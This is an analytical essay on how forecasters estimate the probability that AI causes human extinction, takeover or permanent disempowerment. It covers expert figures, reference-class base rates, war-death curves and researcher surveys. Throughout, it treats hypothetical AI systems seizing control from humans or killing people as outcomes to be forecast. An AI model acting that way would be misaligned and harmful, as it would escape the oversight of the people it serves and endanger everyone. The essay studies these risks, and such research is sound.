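# Estimating the probability that AI causes human extinction, pathway by pathway

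## What event the probability refers to

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is an informal term for a person's estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to end in catastrophe for humanity. L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, drawing on a 2023 New York Times article, traces the term's first use to a Boston programmer in 2009 and credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a computer science researcher, with popularizing it. Researchers, executives and forecasters have since given estimates from far below 1% to above 99%.

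Part of that spread is real disagreement about AI. The rest arises partly because people use one name for several events, so two people who agree about what will happen could still report very different numbers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some speakers use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines the same term as the probability of human extinction only.

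### The outcomes and how they overlap

Extinction is the death of all humans, though some surveys also count a fall in population below a stated number, such as 5,000. Existential catastrophe is a broader term that covers both extinction and a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, meaning what humanity could otherwise have done and become. Filan (2021), an interview with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano for the podcast AXRP, used a working definition of existential risk as a loss comparable to extinction. Christiano measured such losses by the share of potential that disappears.

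AI takeover means that AI systems gain control over the future and humans cannot take it back, whether or not humans survive. Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose the ability to decide what happens to them. A takeover that leaves people alive is a case of disempowerment. Nearly everyone could also be disempowered without an AI takeover, for instance by a human dictator who uses AI to make his rule permanent.

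Existential catastrophe includes the other three, so a consistent forecaster must give it at least as high a probability as they give extinction or takeover. Extinction and takeover overlap, but either could happen without the other, so either could be the more probable. AI systems could take over and keep humans alive, and a pathogen that someone designed with AI's help could kill everybody without any AI system being in charge. A tyranny that lasted a thousand years and then fell would be terrible, but probably not an existential catastrophe, because it would not be permanent and most of humanity's future would still be open.

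### Credence and conditional probability

AI has never caused human extinction, so there is no past frequency from which to calculate the probability. The estimates in this debate are credences, which are probabilities that express how strongly someone believes a claim. People can still form credences carefully or carelessly, and credences must still follow the rules of probability.

The piece of arithmetic that matters most here is conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to the proposition that someone builds AI able to do nearly all human work by 2050. She thinks that if this happens, the chance of AI causing extinction by 2050 is 10%, and that otherwise it is zero. Picture 100 possible futures. Sixty of them contain the powerful AI, and extinction follows in six of those sixty. In symbols, with E for extinction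 and B for the building of powerful AI:

P(E) = P(B) × P(E | B) = 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06

The bar stands for "given". Her conditional estimate is 10% and her unconditional estimate is 6%. Both are correct reports of the same opinion, and a listener who hears only one can't tell whether it is conditional.

### What an estimate has to state

An estimate needs four pieces of information before anyone can compare it with another.

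1. The event. "Doom" and "things going badly" do not pick one out.
2. The deadline. A 10% chance by 2030 is a much more alarming claim than a 10% chance by 2100.
3. What the estimate is conditional on. It may assume that someone builds powerful AI, or that nobody tries to prevent the harm, or it may assume nothing and average over all these possibilities.
4. Whether AI must be the direct cause or only a contributing one. If AI speeds up weapons research and two states then destroy each other with the results, some forecasters will count those deaths and others won't.

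The requirement that a forecast specify an event and a deadline comes from the study of ordinary forecasting. Philip Tetlock, who has spent his career testing expert predictions, realised early on that many experts were too vague to be held to account. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes his solution, which was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a date and wait. Waiting is little use for forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be left to check them if it happened.

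Tetlock is now part of a project that partly avoids this problem by also asking about smaller disasters. In the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI causes losses ranging from a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. For AI killing about a billion people, Harford reports an estimate below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. For a catastrophe from any cause by 2050, the figure is 8.5%. These forecasts specify an event and a date, but the event is not extinction. Extinction would also meet the one-tenth threshold, so the same forecasters should put AI-caused extinction by 2050 below 5% too. Their figures don't limit the probability of an AI takeover in which few people die.

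### One person, several numbers

Christiano's April 2023 post *My views on "doom"*, summarised by Longterm Wiki, is the clearest example of one person answering several versions of the question. He had earlier run OpenAI's language model alignment team, which worked on getting models to pursue the aims their developers intend. The post first separates dying from having a bad future. It then separates dying because of AI from dying soon afterwards of something else in a world that AI has sped up.

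Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. Of this, 15 percentage points were for takeover by systems that humans build, which covers the period until human mental work is basically obsolete. The other 7 were for cases where those systems don't take over but build smarter ones, and a takeover happens later.

He gave a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of the building of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Of that, 11 percentage points are for deaths because of a takeover and 9 are for deaths from other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism.

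His highest estimate, 46%, was the probability that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within the same ten years. He reached it by adding the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without takeover, and another 15% for everything else that could go permanently wrong in a period of very fast change. His examples of the last group were people driving themselves crazy, a permanent dystopia, and unwise commitments.

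The 22% and the 20% can't simply be added, because both include the 11% of cases in which a takeover kills most people. Cutting his totals into cases that do not overlap gives this:

| Case | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover, and most humans die | 11% |
| AI takeover, and most humans survive | 11% |
| No takeover, but most humans die | 9% |
| No takeover, most humans survive, future irreversibly worse in some other way | 15% |
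| None of these | 54% |

The first four rows add up to the 46%, and 26 of those 46 percentage points cover outcomes in which most people are still alive. A journalist could have accurately reported Christiano's P(doom) as 15%, 20%, 22% or 46%.

By "most humans" he meant more than half, so the 20% is not a probability of extinction. However, he labelled the 9% as additional extinction risk when adding up the 46%, and he conceded in the comments that this was imprecise. The 22% also has no deadline, so the table would be misleading if much of that probability fell outside the ten years. When asked, he said that almost all of it falls within them.

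His figures already allow for the efforts he expects people to make to prevent takeover. With no such effort, he told readers who asked, the 15% for human-built systems would become more like 50%, and if the neglect continued indefinitely he would expect an eventual takeover with a probability of perhaps 80–90%. He was uneasy with those answers because it is hard to say what "no effort" would mean when ordinary companies want products that work. The gap between 15% and 50% comes entirely from changing the assumption about prevention, and it is larger than many of the differences between experts.

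Christiano said he wouldn't describe deaths from some later technology as deaths "from AI", though he doubted the distinction would comfort many people. Someone who counts only deaths caused directly by AI would therefore exclude at least some of the 9%.

Christiano wrote that readers should treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, and that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only the 15% had much to do with his day job, and he advised against deferring even to that. The post's structure still shows how much of his worry concerned death and how much concerned control. He was less careful in speech. Al-Sibai reports in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* that on the podcast *Bankless* that year, he gave "something like a 10-20 percent chance" of takeover with many or most humans dead. A listener could take that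 as his figure for either takeover or mass death.

### The figures that reached the public

The argument over these numbers became general news in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew more than 150 million views, according to NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%.

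Hubinger's estimate specifies an event, a deadline and a cause. Most estimates lack at least one of these. Retellings soon confused the details. Ten years from Hubinger's post is 2036, but Shendruk restates the figure as a chance of destruction by 2030, which is roughly when Coxon's "end of the decade" falls. L'Express attributes Hubinger's 10% to Coxon.

Christiano joined OpenAI's board in the same week, and this time he described the danger in words. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. According to Axios, he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, if they build it without more robust alignment. He says only that most people could die if that happens.

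Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, is probably the person whose number the press quotes most. The number is usually 10–20%, and the event keeps changing:

- In 2025 it was the chance of AI eventually taking control away from humans, as TechSpot reported from a CBS interview.
- On the BBC in September 2026 the question was whether AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. Hinton replied that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, and that assuming 1% would be very foolish.
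- Later that month he gave 10–20% for AI causing catastrophic harm and called it a gut feeling, in an interview that NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* describes.
- Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026), reporting on his October interview with the Guardian, gives 10–20% as his estimate for human extinction in the coming decades.

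Taken literally, these answers oddly imply that if AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years and a 10–20% chance of doing so over several decades, at least half of the danger falls in the first ten years. Hinton almost certainly doesn't intend anyone to compare his figures this way. He told the BBC that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate, and he told the Guardian that the point of giving numbers is to convey that the risk is serious, because people who hear that a bus has a 10% chance of crashing don't get on it. His figure is best read as "far too high to ignore", and we can't tell from it whether he expects takeover or extinction.

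Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, calls such predictions unscientific and has put the chance of AI destroying the world by 2030 at 0%. He disagrees with Hinton in spirit, but their deadlines differ, and a person could consistently accept both 0% by 2030 and 20% by 2060.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has mostly given probabilities for a broader event than extinction. In 2025 he told Axios there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Huxiu's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代* (June 2026, in Chinese) summarises an interview with him and gives 10–25% for the collapse of civilisation. By September he had stopped offering a single figure. He told CNN, in remarks quoted by NDTV, that there is some chance of things going wrong but "it's not all that high", and that he now finds it more useful to split the probability by the path the industry takes. He said the chance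 of disaster is very low on the right path but could be higher than 10% on the wrong one. He also considers moving too slowly a wrong path, because the wrong people would then control the technology.

A conditional view like this is compatible with his old way of talking. With invented numbers, suppose the right path carries a 2% risk, the wrong path carries 18%, and each is equally likely. The average is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 18% = 10%, but that single figure doesn't show how much the risk depends on which path people choose.

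Other well-known estimates are less clearly specified. Axios gives Elon Musk's P(doom) as around 20% and that of Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, as 99.99%, but gives no deadline for either. It lists Musk's figure directly after Hinton's for extinction, which suggests but doesn't establish that Musk's also refers to extinction. Simon Fraser University's chart *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns that the estimates vary in their conditions, time horizons and definitions of doom. Different definitions alone probably don't explain the gap between Musk's and Yampolskiy's figures, but nobody can say how much of it they do explain.

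Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, ranks the risk instead of giving a percentage. He calls any guess a wild one, and Axios quotes him describing doom as "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Turning that ranking into a number requires a probability for nuclear war. LeCun has also said that AI may save humanity from extinction, a remark that Proto Thema (2024) set against Hinton's warnings. This remark is about AI's effect on extinction risk from all causes, which is a different quantity. If AI caused extinction in 2% of possible futures and prevented it in 3%, the chance of extinction by AI would be 2%, but building AI would still have lowered the total risk of extinction.

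## Starting from base rates

Once a forecaster has fixed an event and a deadline, she usually starts with a base rate before considering the details of the case. To find it, she chooses a reference class, which is a set of sufficiently similar past events, and calculates how often the bad outcome followed. She then adjusts that frequency for the ways in which her case differs. For example, someone estimating whether a new restaurant will last three years would start with the share of restaurants that do, then consider the menu.

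Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that this "outside view" is much more likely to give a realistic estimate than reasoning from the details of a case. Tetlock reports that the best forecasters habitually take the outside view.

Base rates are hard to apply to human extinction because anyone alive to count past cases will find none. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, points out that extinction would take events that are either historically very improbable or entirely unprecedented. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and hold that human extinction from AI has no reference class. Anyone who still wants a base rate has to take it from other kinds of cases, such as the fate of other species or the effects of earlier inventions.

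### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), made what he believed was the first attempt to do this for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. For each class he calculated a prior, the probability a forecaster would hold before weighing any argument specific to AI. Five of his classes bear on extinction. These are his results for a period of fifty years:

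| Class | What he measured | Lowest to highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent or invasive species | Share of other species that died out | 0–67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance of extinction, given none so far | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | near 0–58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| AI systems to date | Chance of 8 billion deaths | 0–0.10% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
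| Known extinction threats | Estimated chance of extinction | 0–0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

Arithmetic and geometric means treat extreme values differently. The arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, because the smaller number barely affects it. The geometric mean averages the orders of magnitude and is 0.1%.

Freitas-Groff then combined the classes, giving the most weight to species and the next most to known threats. His main range for the probability of extinction by 2070 is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The estimates have a geometric mean of about 0.03% and an arithmetic mean of about 4%, so the choice of mean alone changes the answer more than a hundredfold.

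His fifty years start when superhuman AI arrives, so they would end by the 2070 deadline only if it had arrived by 2020. His figures are better read as conditional on such AI existing, and a forecaster who doubts that it will come soon should lower them.

The species class matters most. It comes from the familiar argument that humans drove other animals extinct, so something smarter than humans might drive humans extinct. About half of all species of megafauna, the very large animals, disappeared shortly after humans arrived. A forecaster who takes humans as the only relevant precedent would start at 50%. But other clever animals haven't caused any extinctions that Freitas-Groff knows of, so he also divided the 50% by the eight species of great ape, which gives 6.25%, and by 450 species of primate, which gives 0.11%. All three calculations use the same facts about the past and differ only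 in which species count as "newly intelligent".

In the Americas and Australia, which humans reached suddenly, 62–80% of the megafauna died out, compared with 11–26% in Eurasia and Africa. Freitas-Groff treats this difference as a rough historical analogy for the worry that AI might improve too quickly for people to adapt.

Known extinction threats give by far the lowest prior. This class treats AI as one of the things people have argued could end humanity, along with asteroids, exploding stars and biological weapons. Freitas-Groff suspects that the result is too low. It is difficult to kill everyone by accident, but unlike an asteroid, an AI system with goals might pursue survivors.

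He puts little trust in the classes for present AI systems and consumer products. For AI systems he had so few deaths to work with that none of the statistical distributions he tried passed a test of fit. (The geometric mean in that row is higher than the highest estimate, which is impossible for an average, so there is presumably a slip somewhere in the calculation.)

### From a count to a prior

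The inventions class shows most clearly how a count becomes a probability. From Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, Freitas-Groff picked those for which he could construct a story of extinction-like catastrophe, then grouped them into distinct categories. His published figure implies nine categories for the fifty-year estimate, none of which caused human extinction.

The raw frequency is 0/9, or zero, but nine survivals can't justify certainty about the tenth case. He therefore used a standard correction, the Jeffreys prior, which amounts to adding half an extinction and half a survival to the record before counting. With n categories and no extinctions:

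P = (0 + 0.5) / (n + 1) = 1 / (2 + 2n)

For n = 9 this gives 1/20, or 5%.

The result depends heavily on what counts as one case. When Freitas-Groff counted individual inventions instead of categories, the prior fell to 0.6%, which corresponds to about 80 inventions. With no inventions on the list, the formula gives 50%. Most of the 5% therefore comes from the correction and very little from history. Freitas-Groff thinks the figure should perhaps serve as an upper bound, because it doesn't account for the hundreds of thousands of years humans have been around.

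He also asked how high the true rate could be without making the record of past inventions very surprising. If each category had carried a 40% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving all nine would be 0.6⁹, or about 1%. The record is therefore good evidence against rates above 40%, but it is little help in distinguishing 5% from 0.05%.

### Control over resources

Freitas-Groff's estimates for AI control over the resources that people now use were much higher, ranging from 5% to 60%, with means of about 16% and 26%. For comparison, humans use about half of the world's land. Corporations, which he treats as a kind of superhuman intelligence made of people, hold more than half of global assets, according to the figures he used. He also extrapolated from automation forecasts and got an AI share of the economy of 34–69% after fifty years.

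The gap between his estimates for control and extinction surprised him. He explains it by pointing out that history contains many cases of a new power taking a large share of resources, and several inventions that transformed the world, but no human extinction. He expects the probability of existential catastrophe to fall between the two estimates, since existential catastrophe also includes permanent disempowerment.

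However, most of these control figures are shares, not probabilities, and an AI share of 30% of the economy does not imply a 30% chance of AI takeover. AI systems could do a third of all work under human direction, and a small group of systems could take over while humans still did most of the work. The figures do support the weaker point that large transfers of power have been much more common than exterminations.

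### Extrapolating from past wars

Another way round the missing data is to look at smaller disasters. The forecaster fits a curve to the death tolls of past wars, then extends it until the toll equals the whole population. She usually chooses a power law:

P(X ≥ x) = (m / x)^α

Here X is the death toll, m is the smallest toll for which the pattern holds, and α is the tail index, which sets how quickly large events become rare. A war ten times as deadly is ten times as rare if α is 1, and a hundred times as rare if α is 2.

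The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a power law to wars and estimated a 3 in 10,000 chance that any given war kills at least 8 billion people. Stephen Clare used this research to estimate about a 1% chance that war causes human extinction over 77 years, or roughly 0.012% a year.

Vasco Grilo thought this was far too high. A power law gives some probability to wars that kill more people than exist, so the true curve must eventually fall faster. In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, he took combatant deaths from 1816 to 2014 as a share of world population, kept the deadliest tenth of years and fitted 111 types of curve to them. He assumed that combatants make up half of all war deaths. The median annual probability of extinction across the 100 best fits was about 1 in 15 trillion. A plain power law fitted to the same years gave 0.0122%, almost exactly Clare's figure.

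Grilo also reports that 102 of the curves fitted the data almost equally well, even though their annual probabilities of extinction ranged from zero to 15.7%. The data provide little basis for choosing between them, because even in the worst year only 0.15% of the world's population was killed in combat roles.

He tried again in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), with records from 1400 to 2000 that include civilians. The records are patchy, so he scaled up the figures for the early centuries using guesses from Peter Brecke, who had compiled the records. He then fitted power laws to smaller and smaller groups of the deadliest years. Using roughly the deadlier half of the years gave a risk similar to Clare's, but using only the 32 deadliest cut the annual risk to about 9 in a trillion, because the tail drops steeply once deaths pass 0.1% of the population in a year.

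Grilo believes that the deadliest years deserve the most weight. That seems reasonable for predicting slightly worse wars, but the worst year in his data killed about 1% of humanity, and extinction would be about a hundred times deadlier. Humanity's survival through the six centuries doesn't rule out Clare's annual figure, because even if that figure had been correct throughout, the chance of surviving would have been about 93%. Aaron Clauset, who has studied the statistics of war for twenty years, told Grilo that such calculations are "fun, but they are not science".

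### Wars and a new kind of agent

Grilo is similarly sceptical about AI. In a comment on *AI might kill everyone*, he guesses that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years, from any cause, is about 1 in 10 million. He starts from the lifespan of a typical mammal species, around a million years, which implies a risk of 1 in 100,000 per decade. He then lowers it because humans live all over the globe and are much more resilient than other mammals.

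This adjustment has a problem. Grilo observes that mammals usually go extinct because of climate change or competition from other species, and he thinks both are much less likely to wipe out humans. But people who worry about AI takeover fear competition from something more capable than us. Whether AI will become such a competitor is the question in dispute, and we can't settle it from the lifespans of past mammals.

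The war data have a similar weakness. In every war on record humans fought other humans, and the winners generally wanted things that didn't require killing everyone. An AI system with different aims might not stop short of that, or it might have no interest in killing anyone. The deadliest past wars don't help us estimate the likelihood of either. Similarly, nobody could have predicted the extinction of giant sloths by fitting a curve to their yearly deaths before humans reached the Americas.

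Clare made a related objection in the comments on *Can a war cause human extinction?*. He conceded that his own estimate was too high, but argued that new technology shifts the whole distribution of possible wars, as bombs and machine guns did before the Second World War. In *How bad could a war get?*, Clare and Martin see no strong reason to expect an upper limit on deaths in a war with AI commanders or autonomous weapons. Grilo replied that weapons also improved enormously between 1400 and 2000, and the tail of the distribution still thins out. This is a fair point about weapons that people aim at each other. But Grilo agreed that a figure as tiny as his war estimate would make no sense for AI itself, and said he would consider the possibility of AI killing everyone separately from great-power war.

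The estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Under a power law with α = 1, a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity must be ten times as likely as one that kills everyone, so extinction can't be more than 10% likely, however good the arguments for it. Someone who expects advanced AI either to stay under control or to kill everyone will reject the curve, because she expects few disasters in between. Grilo says he would raise his estimate a lot if AI killed a million people in one year, but she wouldn't take much comfort if no such disaster came first.

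### How far the starting point settles the answer

Suppose a forecaster now meets evidence that is ten times as likely in a world where AI will cause extinction as in one where it won't. The rules of probability tell her to multiply her odds by ten. Where she ends up depends mostly on where she began:

| Starting point | After the evidence | Strength of evidence needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
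| 1 in 10 million (Grilo's guess) | 1 in a million | about 1,100,000 times |
| 0.03% (Freitas-Groff, geometric mean) | 0.3% | about 370 times |
| 4% (Freitas-Groff, arithmetic mean) | 29% | about 2.7 times |
| 50% (megafauna, humans only) | 91% | already above 10% |

The rows' different deadlines explain only a small part of the gap. Critics call the resulting argument "reference-class tennis" because each side picks the class that supports its view, and the dispute returns to intuitions. Freitas-Groff accepts that there are many classes to choose from but still sees value in comparing them, since some are more plausible than others and it is clear which ones a very high or very low estimate depends on. In his data, only the human record with megafauna supports an extinction prior above 50%. Most of his other classes suggest a risk that is small but too large to dismiss as merely theoretical.

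A base rate is most useful for showing how strong the arguments for a higher estimate have to be. A forecaster who starts at 0.03% and ends at 20% has raised the odds by a factor of about 800, and she should be able to say which reasons justify that increase. She also has to avoid counting a reason twice. If she chose the species class because AI may be more intelligent than people, she can't use that argument again to raise the number.

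## Surveys and forecasting tournaments

Base rates give only a very wide range, so forecasters often look next at what other people think. Several groups have collected estimates of AI risk from hundreds or thousands of people, and journalists often quote the medians as the view of "experts". How informative a median is depends on who answered and on the exact wording of the question.

### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

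AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its best-known survey ran in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in a journal two years later, as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. They described the subject vaguely in the invitation so that people with strong views about AI risk would have no special reason to open it. They offered everyone $50 because the offer had substantially raised the response rate in a pilot.

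Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. In the general version, respondents estimated the probability of "future AI advances" leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The other two versions each changed one element. All respondents also had to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact from high-level machine intelligence, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". High-level machine intelligence means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The means below for the three extinction questions come from the preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

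| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General: AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control: human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Hundred years: AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Long-run impact: "extremely bad", assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

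None of these is a probability of extinction alone, so a respondent's probability of extinction could be well below the answer she gave.

### Why the mean is three times the median

Most people gave low answers to the general question, and a minority gave very high ones. Kauk (2026) reanalysed the data in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* and found that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70%.

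Ten invented answers illustrate the pattern: 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.3%. Almost half of the mean comes from the 80% answer. Without that answer, the mean falls to about 9%, while the median stays at 5%.

Whether a forecaster should use the mean or the median depends on what she thinks of the people with the highest estimates. If she considers all ten people equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct summary, because picking one of them at random and adopting that person's probability gives an overall chance of 16.3%. The median would be 5% whether the highest estimate was 15% or 100%. This limits the effect of careless answers and of large numbers given for emphasis, but it also discards high estimates that people have good reasons for. Newspapers that report only the 5% or only the 16.2% make this choice for their readers, usually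 without saying so.

### How much the wording matters

Respondents received questions at random, so the groups should hold about the same views on average. Their answers should therefore be consistent across groups under the rules of probability, but they are only partly consistent.

The mean answers to the general and hundred-year questions are consistent. The general question includes catastrophes within 100 years, so the hundred-year question should get a lower probability, and its mean is a little lower. Taken at face value, the two means imply that almost nine-tenths of the risk falls within the next century. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which replies to criticism of the survey's methods, uses the same logic to argue that the median view of the general risk must be at least 5%, since the median for the next hundred years alone is 5%.

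The median and mean estimates are both higher for catastrophe through loss of control than for AI catastrophe in general, even though loss of control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe and so can't be more probable than the general event. With groups this size, the gap between 47% and 51% could be chance. Or naming a mechanism may make a disaster easier to picture, which is a familiar reason why people rate a specific story as more likely than the broader event that contains it.

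The biggest problem is with the long-run question, which tells respondents to assume that machines better than people at everything exist. This should raise the estimates of anyone who thinks such machines are the main danger, but the mean probability of catastrophe is 9%, not much more than half the general question's figure. The format is the most likely explanation. The long-run question makes respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, so they have to leave room for the good ones, whereas the general question asks for only one number.

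Elsewhere in the survey, the researchers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans in every task by 2047, but did not give the same chance of machines being able to automate every occupation until 2116, though the two events sound nearly identical. Grace and colleagues treat such gaps as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. They cite a more extreme case in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how they were asked. The graduates gave much lower numbers if they first saw example odds of other rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less suggestible, but this survey did not run that test on them.

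Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the questions as a whole. A separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers offers some support for this objection, since only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. This is consistent with the AI Impacts figures, because a person can assign catastrophe a 10% chance and still worry more about something else. But it suggests that many respondents had no number in mind before they were asked for one.

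A forecaster therefore shouldn't read much into the difference between 5% and 10%. But under every wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome about as bad as extinction.

### Who answered

The 15% response rate is ordinary for a large survey of specialists, and Grace and colleagues found that most groups had responded at similar rates. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI will arrive, and 10.3% about its social effects, so the sample was not mostly activists. But respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes.

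These checks can't measure the views of the 85% who didn't reply. If that group would have averaged 5% on the general question, the mean for everyone invited would be about 6.7% instead of 16.2%. There's no sign of a gap that large, but the possibility is a reason not to treat the decimals as meaningful.

When respondents choose themselves, selection can affect the results more than anything else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered nearly the same question before an event on the subject. Their mean answer was 50.5%, and their median fell in the 40% to 60% band. Self-selection is only part of the explanation, because the organisers asked about "unimpeded" AI advances, offered bands instead of an empty box, and asked more than two years later. But it is probably a large part, because people who spend an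 evening at a talk about AI risk tend to be worried already.

The AI Impacts sample is much better than that, but its members are experts on building AI systems, with no particular training in forecasting or in how governments, firms and armies would behave in a crisis. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the results as one piece of a puzzle.

### The wave of December 2024

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the details. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the same six venues in 2023. The response rate fell to 10%, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

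On the general question, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three wordings, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but opinion probably shifted only slightly. People answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift can move the median from one popular answer to the next. In 2023 about 47% of respondents across the three wordings gave at least 10%, slightly too few to make that the median. A year later 51% did. The mean, which doesn't jump in this way, rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

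Earlier estimates showed no steady trend either. The mean probability researchers gave to extremely bad long-run outcomes fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, even though their median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier over the same period. In the 2024 survey, that date moved earlier again, to 2042.

Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles of the new answers as 1%, 10% and 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. This slightly overstates the disagreement, since about three-quarters of these researchers put the risk at 1% or more, well above Freitas-Groff's geometric mean of 0.03% for extinction. Part of the difference arises because the survey also counts disempowerment. Still, anyone who starts from a very low base rate or puts the risk above 50% disagrees with most of the field.

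The new wave probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts takes its names. The answers were also about 21 months old when they appeared, and AI had changed a lot in the meantime. Opinion may have changed too. When AI Impacts asked researchers in December 2024 which pace of progress would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster and 34% chose slower. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is weak evidence of a trend, because different questions can produce different majorities, as the AI Impacts results show. A wish to slow down also doesn't translate into any particular probability.

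### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Survey respondents give whatever number comes to mind in a few minutes. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a slower method. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had domain experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts) argue for four months. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that they would combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction and converge on good estimates.

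The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's arguments and could revise its forecasts once more.

Prizes for accuracy work only on questions that resolve within a few years. For questions that resolve later, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. It also offered rewards for written arguments that improved other people's accuracy. Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to think hard and understand the other side. It can't correct a mistake that a whole group shares, because a participant who expects the others to make that mistake earns more by predicting it than by giving a more accurate answer.

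The tournament's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives these two numbers the other way round, which must be a mistake, because Grace and colleagues report that 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction from AI.

That question asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and it counted a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction. Grace and colleagues give these medians, with 95% confidence intervals:

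| Group | Median | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters', but the AI experts were a small group, and their interval overlaps with the superforecasters'. The other two expert groups are clearly separate from the superforecasters, so the broader finding that specialists were more worried is better supported than the eightfold ratio.

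Participants also estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median was 12% for AI experts and about 2.1% for superforecasters. The median estimate for extinction was a quarter of the median for catastrophe among AI experts (3/12), and a little under a fifth among superforecasters (0.38/2.1). These ratios are only a rough guide to what any individual thinks, but the two groups seem to have roughly agreed on how often an AI catastrophe would go on to kill everyone, and to have disagreed mostly about whether one would happen.

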